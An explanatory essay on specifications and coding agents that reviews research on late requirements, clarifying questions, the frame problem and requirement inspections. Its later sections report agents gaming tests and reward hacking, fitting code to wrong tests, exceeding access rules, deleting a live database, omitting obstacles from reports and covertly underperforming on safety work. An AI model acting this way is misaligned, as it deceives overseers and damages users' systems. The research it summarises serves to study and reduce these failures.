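In 1982, William Swartout and Robert Balzer argued that specification and implementation are inevitably intertwined. The accepted ideal was to finish the specification before deciding how to build the system. They said this fails because the available technology may be unable to do what the specification requires, and because nobody can foresee all the consequences of a specification. Their example was a machine that sorts packages by sliding them down a chute and through a series of switches into bins. A natural first specification is that every package must reach the correct bin. But packages slide at different speeds,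 and two may arrive so close together that a switch has no time to move between them. Someone then has to decide what should happen to the second package, but the question may not occur to anyone until design work begins.

If Swartout and Balzer are right, a person cannot approve a complete specification at the start and then only check that the software conforms to it. Later work on human projects supports them. *Requirements Change* (Davis, Nurmuliani and colleagues, 2008) cites estimates that 20% to 53% of a project's original documented requirements change before the project ends. Some change because people's needs change, and others because people come to better understand needs they already had, for example after trying a prototype.

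Managers often try to limit such changes, because projects with many of them tend to run late, cost more and have more defects. Davis and colleagues argue, without data of their own, that a project can easily keep its documented requirements stable by ignoring what users now need. It may finish on time, within budget and with few recorded defects, and still deliver software that fails its users. The same argument applies to a conformance check, whose results look best when nobody updates the specification.

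Lutz and Mikulski (2004) report in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers of complex systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements during operation. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, a small study of seven spacecraft, they found that the changes that followed post-launch anomalies mostly added requirements for rare events or for hardware that had failed or reached its limits, and rarely corrected an earlier mistake.

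### Late requirements in coding-agent sessions

In a September 2026 study, summarised in Daniel Vaughan's blog post *The 2× Rework Tax* (2026), Jiang, Cheng and colleagues examined how late requirements affect coding agents' work. They replayed 3,553 real sessions and looked for requirements that the user stated after the agent had begun to edit files. Between 18% and 22% of the sessions that started cleanly contained at least one such requirement.

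In the five edits after such a requirement, agents deleted or replaced an average of 57.5 lines of their own code, compared with 29.4 after comparable edits without a new requirement (ratio 1.96, 95% confidence interval 1.31 to 2.82). Nearly three quarters of the overwritten lines had survived at least three earlier edits, so agents were mostly replacing code that had seemed settled.

These line counts are rough. In a validation sample, only 40% of the lines counted as overwritten really were, partly because a renamed file can look like a deleted one. Stricter matching of the edits lowered the ratio to 1.66, with an interval from 0.97 to 2.71, which includes 1, or no difference.

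The reasons for the late requirements don't necessarily count against Swartout and Balzer, even though only 16% were reactions to what the agent had built and 82% expressed a preference. Daniel Vaughan's blog concludes that users could almost always have stated these preferences at the start. The data don't establish this, because a transcript shows when a user stated a preference, not when they first had it. A user who sees invoices sorted by number and asks for the newest first may never have thought about the order before.

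The sessions came from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection recorded by developers who had agreed to log their work. The most common type of user in it is the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and corrects the agent's output in detail. Users who change the goal midway are less common. This fits a weaker version of the intertwining argument, in which people know from the start what the software is for but work out many of the details only when they have something to correct.

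Late details may also be more common than 18% to 22%, depending on what counts as late. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) reconstructs programming tasks from real sessions, and 87.6% of the tasks draw on something the user wrote after the opening message. That figure includes details that users added before any coding began.

Jiang and colleagues also tested two agents on 25 tasks, stating a constraint either at the start or in a second round. In the second round, the agents that had just learned of the constraint rewrote 9.3 lines on average, compared with 0.1 for those that already knew it. Final test correctness was 92.9% with the late constraint and 95.0% with the early one.

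So an agent can usually accommodate a small late constraint with little extra work once somebody states it. But an incomplete specification can still do harm. In the experiment, the constraint was always stated eventually, and the researchers knew what it was and could test for it. In real work, some requirements never occur to the user. Omitting them causes no rewriting and no test failures, so the session looks like one that went smoothly.

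Even when users state every requirement, an agent's success can depend on how the specification was revised. In *SpecPath* (2026), agents received a specification either directly or through a series of revisions that ended with the same meaning. Average success rates were almost equal, but in 35 of 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct version, it failed after at least one of the revision histories. Some of these failures may be chance, because agents' results vary from one attempt to the next.

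### How the specification, tests and code drift apart

Suppose the invoice company decides that customers may download invoices only from the last ten years. The existing test requests last year's invoice and checks that the response is a PDF, so it still passes whether or not anyone implements the limit. A test can reveal a changed decision only if the old and new rules require different results for the case it uses. Nobody had a reason to test an eleven-year-old invoice when there was no limit.

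If such a test does exist, it checks that the old invoice downloads, so it passes while the code is out of date and fails as soon as somebody corrects the code to follow the new rule. An agent instructed to make every test pass may then undo the correction. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) reports a similar case from an experiment. The model Qwen 3.8 Max was working on a mail system and had the published standard for a mail command in its working folder. It reversed the order of the command's arguments, against the standard, to match a test it had written itself.

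The specification can also become outdated when the code changes. If a developer asks for the ten-year limit in a chat, the agent may update the code and the tests but not the specification. Every test then passes, but the specification still requires all past invoices, and the next agent may treat it as correct.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) shows how readily agents follow outdated instructions. The researchers gave two agents 40 projects in which AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, no longer matched the code. Where the two conflicted, Claude Code followed the existing code in 7.5% of its choices and OpenAI's Codex CLI in 0.8%. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the outdated file, and in 17 of those 20 the project's original tests then failed.

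One extra sentence of instructions raised the shares to 94.4% and 88.3% and stopped the rewriting. But following the code is right only when the file is out of date. If the code contains a mistake, a later agent that follows it will preserve the mistake. With the extra sentence, both agents also reported the conflicts in all 160 runs, which is probably more useful because a person can then decide whether the file or the code is wrong.

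Teams may go a long time without noticing a conflict between specification and code. The practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed mostly described comparing the two when they completed a change, not at intervals afterwards. The researchers also found a trade-off in including technical detail in a specification. It may help the agent write the code, but it goes out of date whenever the code changes.

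### When updates are cheap

Specifications used to go out of date partly because maintaining them was tedious and expensive. An agent can now draft or revise one in minutes. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a change to the basic architecture of a program with 717,000 lines of code. An agent compared the specification for the change with the existing code in 14 sessions, which took about eight hours in total. Few teams would have paid people to check a document that many times. The agent made about 85 corrections and raised the number of affected files from 110 to 160. In the last session, it found nothing more to correct. This was a single project, and the number of corrections is partly an estimate because some of the records were lost.

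A team can have an agent compare the specifications with the code every night and list the differences, so there is much less excuse for specifications that contradict the code.

Even with a correct specification, an agent may fail to change the code correctly. *Take It From Here* (2026) tests agents that take over existing projects. When the researchers supplied the correct current requirements, the share of runs that kept existing functions intact rose from 51% to 91%, but the share that passed the tests for the requested changes rose only from 6.3% to 9.0%. The researchers suspect that agents leave earlier assumptions in the code or edit only part of what needs to change.

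Comparing a specification with the code also cannot show whether the specification is right about the world. Updating the specification to match the code can turn a mistake into an approved requirement. If an agent had done this for the Polar Lander, it might have added that the software stores a touchdown signal until landing. The specification would then have described the software more accurately, but the engines would still have stopped at 40 metres.

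Listing the domain assumptions in the specification, each with its reason, and checking them while the software runs would help more. The invoice system could raise an alarm when two invoices share a number, or when somebody uses the same login in two distant cities within an hour. An agent can write such alarms quickly once a person has identified the assumption. A new retention rule would not set off any of them. Someone has to hear about the rule and realise that it affects the invoice specification, but the person who hears about it may work in the legal department and not know the specification exists.

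## What does a coding agent do where the specification is silent?

A coding agent can't be expected to ask about a new retention rule that only the legal department knows about, but it encounters many other gaps during the work because it has to decide something before it can continue. The invoice company's specification, "A signed-in customer can download past invoices as PDF", doesn't mention invoices the company issued by mistake and later cancelled. The code must either include them or leave them out. The agent can ask, choose and report the choice, or choose silently. It can also add something nobody requested.

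| What the agent does | Example | What the supervisor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Asks | Asks whether customers should be able to download cancelled invoices | A question, before the code exists |
| Chooses and reports | Leaves them out and mentions this in its summary | A finished feature, passing tests and a note |
| Chooses silently | Leaves them out | A finished feature and passing tests |
| Adds something | Also builds a function that emails an invoice to any address | A finished feature and passing tests, and perhaps a new button |

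When the agent fills a gap without saying so, the supervisor sees exactly what they would have seen if the specification had covered cancelled invoices. One practitioner told Claudino and colleagues that the agent is "making a decision even if I don't". They add that once the code exists, it is hard to tell which assumptions came from the developer and which from the agent.

Most of the choices a specification leaves to the agent are harmless, such as the names of variables or the order of steps. An agent makes hundreds of them in an afternoon, and approving each one would be about as much work for a supervisor as writing the program. Oversight therefore depends on whether agents recognise the choices that a person would want to make.

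### How often agents ask

Two earlier benchmarks began to measure this. HumanEvalComm, by Wu and Fard, tested whether language models ask useful questions about short programming problems. Ambig-SWE, by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, moved the test to existing software projects. It left information out of issue reports and let agents question a simulation of the person who filed them. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes both as forerunners.

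In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) made the gaps harder to spot, because most appear only once the agent has started work. They took 150 tasks from existing software projects and 150 database queries, and put three to five gaps into each. A gap could be a missing value, an ambiguous phrase or two contradictory requirements. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the gaps. The table shows the share of software tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

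| Model | All information given (%) | Agent has to ask (%) | Gaps the agent asked about (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 also had the best result on the database queries, where it asked about 61.2% of the gaps. It solved 39.3% of those tasks, compared with 90.7% when it had all the information.

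Part of this drop is arithmetic. If an agent asks about each gap independently with probability p, it closes all k gaps with probability p<sup>k</sup>. With four gaps, an agent that asks about each one 35% of the time closes all four only 1.5% of the time, and even an agent that asks 80% of the time closes all four only 41% of the time. A specification for a real feature can easily have more than four gaps.

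In real work, however, many guesses are right. Trinh and colleagues deliberately excluded tasks where guessing often works, keeping only those that reference models solved at most 5% of the time without asking. Their figures therefore measure how often agents notice that they lack information, and provide little evidence of how often ordinary projects fail. All four models are also several releases old.

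The GPT models mostly didn't notice the gaps and worked confidently from wrong beliefs. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more of the gaps but often failed to act on its doubts. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but still submitted its work. A supervisor who reads only the result would mistake this for an ordinary finished task, unless the agent repeated its doubts in the final message.

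### Agents ask about goals more than limits

Agents are more likely to ask for clarification when missing information stops them from working than when it might lead them to cause damage. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* on 69 routine software operation and maintenance tasks, such as deleting old code branches or rolling back a release. They reworded each instruction in 32 ways, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target and how much harm a mistake could do.

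Across five combinations of model and agent software, agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. In 27.0% to 46.3% of runs, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. How precisely the instruction identified its target mattered most. Among runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were correct and stayed within bounds when the instruction named one exact object, compared with 8.6% when it used the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one".

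Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but the potential for damage hardly affected their behavior. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the task concerned a contained, low-impact system, and in 64.0% when a mistake could spread through a shared or live one. Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target gives the agent a concrete question to ask, such as which of three old branches the user means, while a dangerous command does not. The models in this study were small or old, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and the researchers had switched off the confirmation prompts that many users keep on.

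*AM-Bench* found a similar pattern with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. For this benchmark, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote complete instructions for 48 computer tasks, then removed the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the restrictions on the agent's actions. They ran five models in four agent programs. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the table shows what happened without help.

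| Information missing | Agent asked (%) | Completed the task (%) | Kept to the restrictions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.0 | 98.7 |
| Goal | 31.8 | 13.8 | 92.5 |
| Context | 15.6 | 21.0 | 91.9 |
| Restrictions | 4.9 | 77.5 | 4.7 |

A coding agent usually gets stuck when the specification leaves out the goal, but when it leaves out restrictions, the agent finishes the task as often as when they are stated and almost never asks whether any exist.

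The 4.7% looks worse than it is, because Huang and colleagues placed tools that open protected data next to ordinary ones and judged the agents by rules that nobody had told them. The top row of the table is encouraging, since agents that knew the restrictions followed them nearly every time. Restrictions are therefore the most valuable thing for a supervisor to write down, because the agent is likely to follow them but unlikely to ask about them.

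Checking the result does not reveal such violations. One task was to compile a report from a website's access logs. In 12 runs with complete or ambiguous instructions, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced byte-for-byte identical reports, so any test of the report would have given the same result for all 12. According to the published scores, however, the model had broken an access rule in five of those runs, and in one it had opened secret material that the report didn't need.

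### What changes when agents ask first

Experiments in which the agent has to ask questions before it starts are more informative. Li and colleagues built 100 tasks from real jobs that had each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Another AI model played the client and answered the agent's questions from the complete requirements, and a third model checked its answers. The agent was instructed to clarify critical details before writing any code. It then had to finish the software alone. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the software passed every acceptance test.

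| Model | No questions allowed | Questions first | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

Asking questions closed more than half of the gap between having only the client's first request and having all the information. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models that went through the question phase, passed 67% of the tasks.

Some of the improvement comes from technical details that the tests depend on, such as how to start the program and what form its output takes. A real client might not care about those. Real clients are also busier and less well informed than a simulated one that knows every requirement. Depending on the model, agents still gave wrong accounts of 2.8% to 6.4% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained to them.

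Still, the experiment resembles the planning modes of commercial coding agents, in which the agent studies the project and questions the user before changing anything. Trinh and colleagues note that Claude Code has a tool for asking the user questions, and that OpenAI's Codex and the editor Cursor offer interactive modes. These features are worth using because much of what a client has to add can come out early. In the Upwork conversations that Li and colleagues analysed, clients stated an average of 69.2% of their later requirements within the first quarter of the exchange.

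Asking questions at the start works only if the agent first inspects what it will be working on. When Trinh and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 ask its questions from only the description of a database task, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. One gap, for instance, was which of seven similar columns held the "overall" rating, and the agent could not know those columns existed without seeing the database. An agent therefore also needs to be able to stop and ask again partway through the task, when the user may be doing something else.

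Developers can train models to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for questions that targeted missing information and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database queries also helped with software tasks. In *CLEAT* (2026), a trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, though these were not specifically about coding. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model on incomplete software tasks to prefer questions that affect the result and that users can answer. The model did as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

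How often an agent asks questions also depends on the program that runs the model. Ji and colleagues found that the same model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked questions in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex but in only 10.5% inside the open-source program OpenCode, where it more often stopped after producing a plan. They suspect the difference arises because Codex makes asking an explicit option. An organisation can therefore get more questions from its agents by changing tools, without waiting for a better model.

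It is not always better for an agent to ask more questions. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Perhaps nearly all of those requests deserved approval, but people who routinely click "yes" may start to answer real questions the same way.

A rough rule is that a question is worthwhile if

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, L is the cost of a wrong guess and c is the cost of answering. If there is a 20% chance that the invoice company wants cancelled invoices included, and a mistake would take two hours to discover and correct, guessing costs 24 minutes on average. A question that takes two minutes is well worth it. For the colour of the download button, even a 50% chance of being wrong doesn't justify an interruption if changing it takes a minute.

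Agents may estimate p fairly well. The harm L from a mistake is harder to estimate because it depends on what happens outside the software. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested behaved much the same whether a mistake would be minor or serious. A person can supply this information in the specification, for example by stating that the agent must ask about anything that affects who can see an invoice.

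Choosing and reporting suits the cases in between, where the guess is probably right and easy to reverse. Agents seem to do this when told to. In the experiment with outdated instruction files, one added sentence got two agents to report every conflict they met. But a list of 80 assumptions at the end of a long session is little more useful than no list, so the agent should put the ones that affect users at the top.

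### Why nobody can list everything that must not happen

Questions help only with gaps that somebody can recognise, but there is no end to the things that the software or the agent must not do. The specification for downloading invoices requires that the customer receives a PDF. A program that also marks every downloaded invoice as paid meets that requirement. To rule this out, the company would have to specify that a download does not change the payment status, the amount, the customer's address or anything else it stores.

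Alexander Borgida, John Mylopoulos and Raymond Reiter analysed this difficulty for software specifications in the 1990s. They called it the frame problem, a term from AI research on how to describe what an action leaves unchanged. If a system has m operations and n kinds of data, and each operation changes only a few kinds, a complete specification needs almost m × n statements that a given operation does not change a given kind of data. With 50 operations and 200 kinds of data, that is nearly 10,000 statements, almost all too obvious for anyone to write.

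Adding "and nothing else changes" to each operation is shorter but often too strict. A download, for example, may need to add an entry to the access log or update the date of the customer's last visit. Instead, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter proposed that the specification state, for each data item, what may change it. "Only a payment or a correction by the accounts department changes an invoice's payment status" rules out the faulty download and also covers any operation added later. For m operations and n data items, this takes about n statements instead of m × n.

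It works when somebody can list the data. But a coding agent acts on a whole computer and every other system its passwords open. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 case at the company PocketOS. An agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. Its instructions did not confine it to that copy, and it deleted the company's live database along with backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on PocketOS. Someone writing a test for the staging task would have had no reason to check whether the live database still existed.

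Few people would think to write "do not delete the live database" in a request about staging, and those who did would still have left out the customer records, the email account and the payment system. Stating what the agent may change and forbidding everything else is more practical, and it was enough to stop unrequested actions in the study by Qu and colleagues. Better still, the company can give the agent a password that works only in the staging environment, so that the safety of its live systems doesn't depend on how the agent interprets an instruction.

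Such limits are harder to draw around systems that many services share. When a task changed a single bounded object, such as one file or one ticket, the agents in Ji and colleagues' study exceeded the necessary scope in 14% to 38% of runs, depending on the type of task. The rates were 60% and 77% for settings that direct traffic or control the capacity of a whole system. The agent needs access to those settings to do its job, but that access also lets it affect everything connected to them. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping a person in the loop for this kind of work.

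Nobody knows how often agents add unwanted things in everyday use. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, mostly the kind users post on GitHub and discussion forums. In *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, the site classifies 43.4% of them as "overeagerness" and 17.2% as destructive actions. About 41% of the incidents did no real damage, and 3.4% did irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, an AI model assigned the labels, and there is no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. The figures therefore suggest only that overeager agents are a common complaint.

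### Departures that look like compliance

An agent that leaves out cancelled invoices because nobody mentioned them has made an honest guess, but an agent may also know what the user wants and take a shortcut that only appears to deliver it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. This is especially awkward for a supervisor who relies on those checks, because the agent is aiming to pass them rather than to do what the user wants.

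Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, with results for 20 models on 25 scenarios in which agents carry out ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest rate (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

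In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report, but it would have passed a check of the free space.

Telling agents that tests alone decide whether their work is accepted may encourage cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on groups of agents built on six frontier models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of the agents that then saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it went on to cheat. Spec-driven development often works the same way, with several agents sharing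 a project and their work accepted if it passes the tests. A team can at least hide some tests from the agents and remove rejected cheats from the shared record.

An agent can also mislead a supervisor by leaving things out of its report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests these models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced these omissions. Suppose that the invoice company's agent cannot find the file with the current tax rates and fills in plausible ones to finish the job. The supervisor can correct this in a minute if the agent mentions it, but otherwise the company sends out wrong invoices. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published the same month, reports that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra,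 did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

Asking the agent afterwards is not a reliable remedy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, which AISI defines as going outside the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule. When the testers asked them about it, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that searched the records may have missed cases.

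A better specification helps less with cheating than with honest guessing. An agent that guesses lacks information, and supplying it removes the cause, which is why full requirements raised GPT-5.6 Luna from 6% to 75% on the Upwork tasks. A cheating agent often already has the information. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs when the instructions didn't mention cheating, and in 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

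That is a large improvement for a few lines of text. But eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more under instructions meant to prevent it. Agents also searched the web for published solutions less often and turned to probing the test infrastructure instead. A list of forbidden shortcuts has the same weakness as a list of forbidden side effects, because the agent can find one that isn't on the list.

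A supervisor often cannot tell from the finished work whether an agent guessed at something the specification didn't cover or cheated to pass a test. An agent might exclude cancelled invoices because the specification didn't mention them, or because including them made a test fail and excluding them was the quickest way to make it pass. The code and test results could be the same in both cases. To find out, someone would have to check the record of the agent's work to see whether the test failed before the agent excluded the invoices.

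## Can people find a specification's defects by reading it?

If nobody notices that a specification leaves out cancelled invoices, the coding agent has to guess how to handle them. The person who approves the draft can catch the omission before any code exists. Researchers have measured how much careful readers catch since at least 1990, mostly in experiments on *inspection*, the structured reading of a document to find defects.

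### How an inspection works

Michael Fagan defined the basic process in 1976. In his version, people read the document alone mainly to prepare for a meeting. In a common later version, several people first read it separately and write down every defect they see, then meet to compare lists. One of them paraphrases each requirement aloud, another records the defects, and a moderator runs the meeting. The team drops anything that turns out not to be a defect, and the authors repair the rest.

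To measure how well readers find defects, researchers need a document whose defects they already know. They either plant defects or list all the natural ones they can find themselves. The detection rate is the share of these known defects that the readers report.

Experimenters can plant an omission only by thinking of a requirement and leaving it out, so detection rates measured this way don't cover requirements that nobody thought of.

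### Checklists and scenarios

In 1995 Porter, Votta and Basili published an experiment that compared three ways of reading specifications, using 48 graduate students in computer science. Porter and Votta repeated it with 18 professional developers from Lucent Technologies in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*. Teams of three inspected two specifications, one for monitoring the water level in a steam generating system (24 pages, 42 known defects) and one for a car's cruise control (31 pages, 26 known defects). None of the defects were planted for the experiment. Each person had two hours alone with a document before the team met.

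Every reader received a list of defect types, and "ad hoc" readers got no other help. Checklist readers also got detailed questions from several industrial checklists, which typically cover points such as whether all interfaces are clearly defined. Scenario readers each followed a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of defect, such as inconsistent data types or missing and ambiguous functions. The table shows the teams' average detection rates.

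| Way of reading | Water level, students (%) | Water level, professionals (%) | Cruise control, students (%) | Cruise control, professionals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | 43 | 24 | 31 | 27 |
| Checklist | 41 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| Scenarios | 57 | 43 | 45 | 33 |

Scenarios did best in every column and the checklist did worst. Among the students, the gap between the checklist and ad hoc reading could be due to chance, but the professionals did significantly worse with the checklist than with ad hoc reading. Porter and Votta argue that the usual checklist question is too general and gives the reader no method for answering it. The form that worked so well in the Rio de Janeiro security experiment was more specific, because each row stated a particular requirement to look for.

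Porter and Votta estimated that the scenarios addressed only about half of the defects that the checklist covered, yet readers using scenarios found more defects than readers using the checklist. Most teams with scenarios still missed around half of the known defects or more.

The professionals found fewer defects than the students in all six comparisons. Each of the professionals' figures is an average of only two teams. The students may also have had an advantage, because they were taking a course in formal methods and most of each document was in a formal tabular notation. Still, the results give no reason to assume that a working developer reads specifications better than a student.

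The meetings added nothing on balance. The professional teams found another 5.0% of the defects during meetings but failed to record 6.7% that a member had already found. The student teams gained 3.9% and lost 7.2%. Porter and Votta suggest that some people let colleagues talk them out of correct findings, while others forgot what they had seen or couldn't reconstruct it. Merging the members' lists instead would avoid these losses, but someone would still have to remove the false alarms.

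### Giving the reader something to make

Perspective-based reading goes further than a scenario by having readers produce something from the specification. In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues assigned each reader one of three roles. Testers wrote tests for every requirement, designers drafted a high-level design, and users wrote a user's manual. As they worked, readers answered questions specific to their role. Testers, for example, asked whether they had enough information to write the test and whether a programmer might interpret the requirement differently.

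Readers may notice a gap in a requirement when they have to work from it, as did the designers whom Bell and Thayer observed. A person might read "a signed-in customer can download past invoices" without questioning it, but to write a test for it they must choose a customer and an invoice, and may then wonder whether the invoice has to belong to that customer.

The readers were software developers at NASA, 12 in a pilot study in 1994 and 14 in a second run in 1995. They inspected two specifications of everyday systems, a cash machine and a parking garage, and two from NASA's flight software. The cash machine specification had 29 planted defects, the parking garage specification had 27, and the NASA specifications had 15 each. The readers used NASA's usual method on the first day and the new one two days later. Basili and colleagues also simulated teams by combining the lists of three readers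 after the experiment. The table gives the detection rates for 1995.

| Readers and documents | Usual method (%) | Perspective-based (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, everyday systems | 24.6 | 32.1 |
| Individuals, NASA documents | 47.2 | 51.2 |
| Simulated teams, everyday systems | 48.2 | 62.4 |
| Simulated teams, NASA documents | 79.3 | 85.3 |

Three of the four improvements were statistically significant, but the one for individuals on the NASA documents could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). In the pilot study, none of the four comparisons was significant at the usual 5% level. Practice may also explain some of the improvement, because everyone used the new method second and no control group repeated the old one.

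Reading conditions seem to have mattered more than the reading method. With their usual method, individuals found 13.6% of the defects in the NASA documents in the pilot study and 47.2% in 1995. Between the two runs, the researchers shortened the NASA reading, added training with a sample document and moved the readers from their own desks, where the telephone could ring, to a classroom. The participants were also different, so it is unclear which change made the difference. But a person who approves specifications between other tasks works in conditions closer to the pilot's.

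Experience in the assigned role hardly affected the results. According to Basili and colleagues, less experienced developers seemed to follow the method more closely, while more experienced ones tended to fall back on old habits. One experienced developer wrote, "I reverted to what I normally do."

It is less clear that readers in the three roles find different defects. On the cash machine document in 1995, the designers found 11 defects, nine of which the testers or the users also found. When other researchers later gave 30 readers one role each, readers in different roles did not differ significantly in which defects they found. The benefit may therefore come mostly from having to make something. If so, a supervisor working alone could get much of it by drafting a few tests or a page of the manual.

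Measurements of the text can also direct a reader's attention. In *A Controlled Experiment for Evaluating a Metric–Based Reading Technique for Requirements Inspection*, Bernárdez, Genero and colleagues had 146 students in Seville look for natural defects in use cases. Some worked from a checklist. Others also received measurements of each use case, such as its number of steps, and rules for interpreting them. For example, a use case usually has four to nine steps, and one with fewer is more likely to be incomplete. The students with the measurements found more defects, but they took longer, so they found no more per minute. Training also mattered. Four students who had attended the checklist training but then had to use the measurements found so little that Bernárdez and colleagues left them out of the analysis.

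### Adding more readers

If one team misses half of the defects, another might find some of them. *N-Fold inspection* (Martin and Tsai, 1990) proposed having several independent teams inspect the same document and combining their results. In the pilot study, teams of three fourth-year students had six hours to inspect a 22-page requirements document for railway traffic control, into which the researchers had put 99 defects. *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* (Schneider, Tsai and Martin, 1992) repeated the experiment with nine teams and confirmed that a single team finds few of the defects.

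In *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi report the figures from that repetition and add six experiments of their own in Israel. They used a two-page document with 18 planted defects, for a costume shop, and a three-page document with 17, for an automatic missile launcher. The first costume shop row in the table averages the results of three experiments for up to seven teams.

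| Document | Readers | One team (%) | All teams together (%) | Number of teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway control | Fourth-year students | 35.1 | 77.8 | 9 |
| Costume shop | Fourth-year students | 38.9 | 83.3 | 7 |
| Missile launcher | Fourth-year students | 36.0 | 76.4 | 8 |
| Costume shop | Students after one year | 22.9 | 62.1 | 8 |
| Missile launcher | Students after one year | 20.1 | 58.8 | 7 |

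A team of three fourth-year students found little more than a third of the defects, even in a two-page document. More time didn't seem to help, as a class given 40 minutes to review the costume shop specification did about as well as a class given 20.

Additional teams did help, but less than one might expect. If every defect were equally easy to find and the teams worked independently, each team would miss a given defect with probability 0.649, and nine teams would together find

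1 − 0.649<sup>9</sup> ≈ 98%

of the defects in the railway document. They found 77.8%. The teams worked separately, so the likely explanation is that some defects are much harder to see than others, and most teams miss the same ones. In one of the costume shop experiments, seven teams between them never found three of the 18 defects.

Kantorowitz and colleagues describe this with a simple model that ranks the defects from easiest to hardest to find. A single team has a 90% chance of finding the easiest one, and the chance falls linearly to zero along the list. For fourth-year students, it reaches zero about 80% of the way through, so no number of such teams would find the last fifth of the defects. The average chance over the first 80% is 45%, so one team should find 0.8 × 45% = 36% of all defects, close to the results in the table. For students after one year, the chance reaches zero about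 60% of the way through.

These ceilings are extrapolations, because a hundred teams might find a defect that nine missed. Kantorowitz and colleagues suggest a ceiling of about 90% for professionals, but that is a guess, and the Lucent results do not support it. The general pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. A second and a third reader find many new defects, and after that each new reader mostly finds what others have already found.

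### Are omissions harder to find?

Readers seem likely to overlook omissions more often than other defects, but the defect counts from industry could not show whether they do. The experiments provide slight but inconclusive evidence that they do.

The costume shop document contained seven contradictory or ambiguous passages and 11 omissions. If Kantorowitz and colleagues number the defects in the same order throughout their paper, the three that all seven teams missed were omissions. The document did not provide for online help, define what an invoice contains, or distinguish seasonal stock from other stock. However, if all 18 defects had been equally hard to find, three missed at random would all have been omissions about 20% of the time. The defects found most often are slightly better evidence of a difference. Of the five that at least five teams found, four were contradictions, although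 contradictions and ambiguities made up only seven of the 18. All of this evidence comes from one class exercise with a short document.

In an experiment with another class, the instructor forgot to tell the students to look for missing information and missing functions as well. They found only a few such defects, and the researchers discarded the results. People who read a document for errors evidently tend to check only what it contains, unless someone tells them to look for omissions too.

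A list of specific rules helps readers find omissions, as the security experiment showed. Without one, a reader will notice an omission only if they happen to know the missing rule and think of it.

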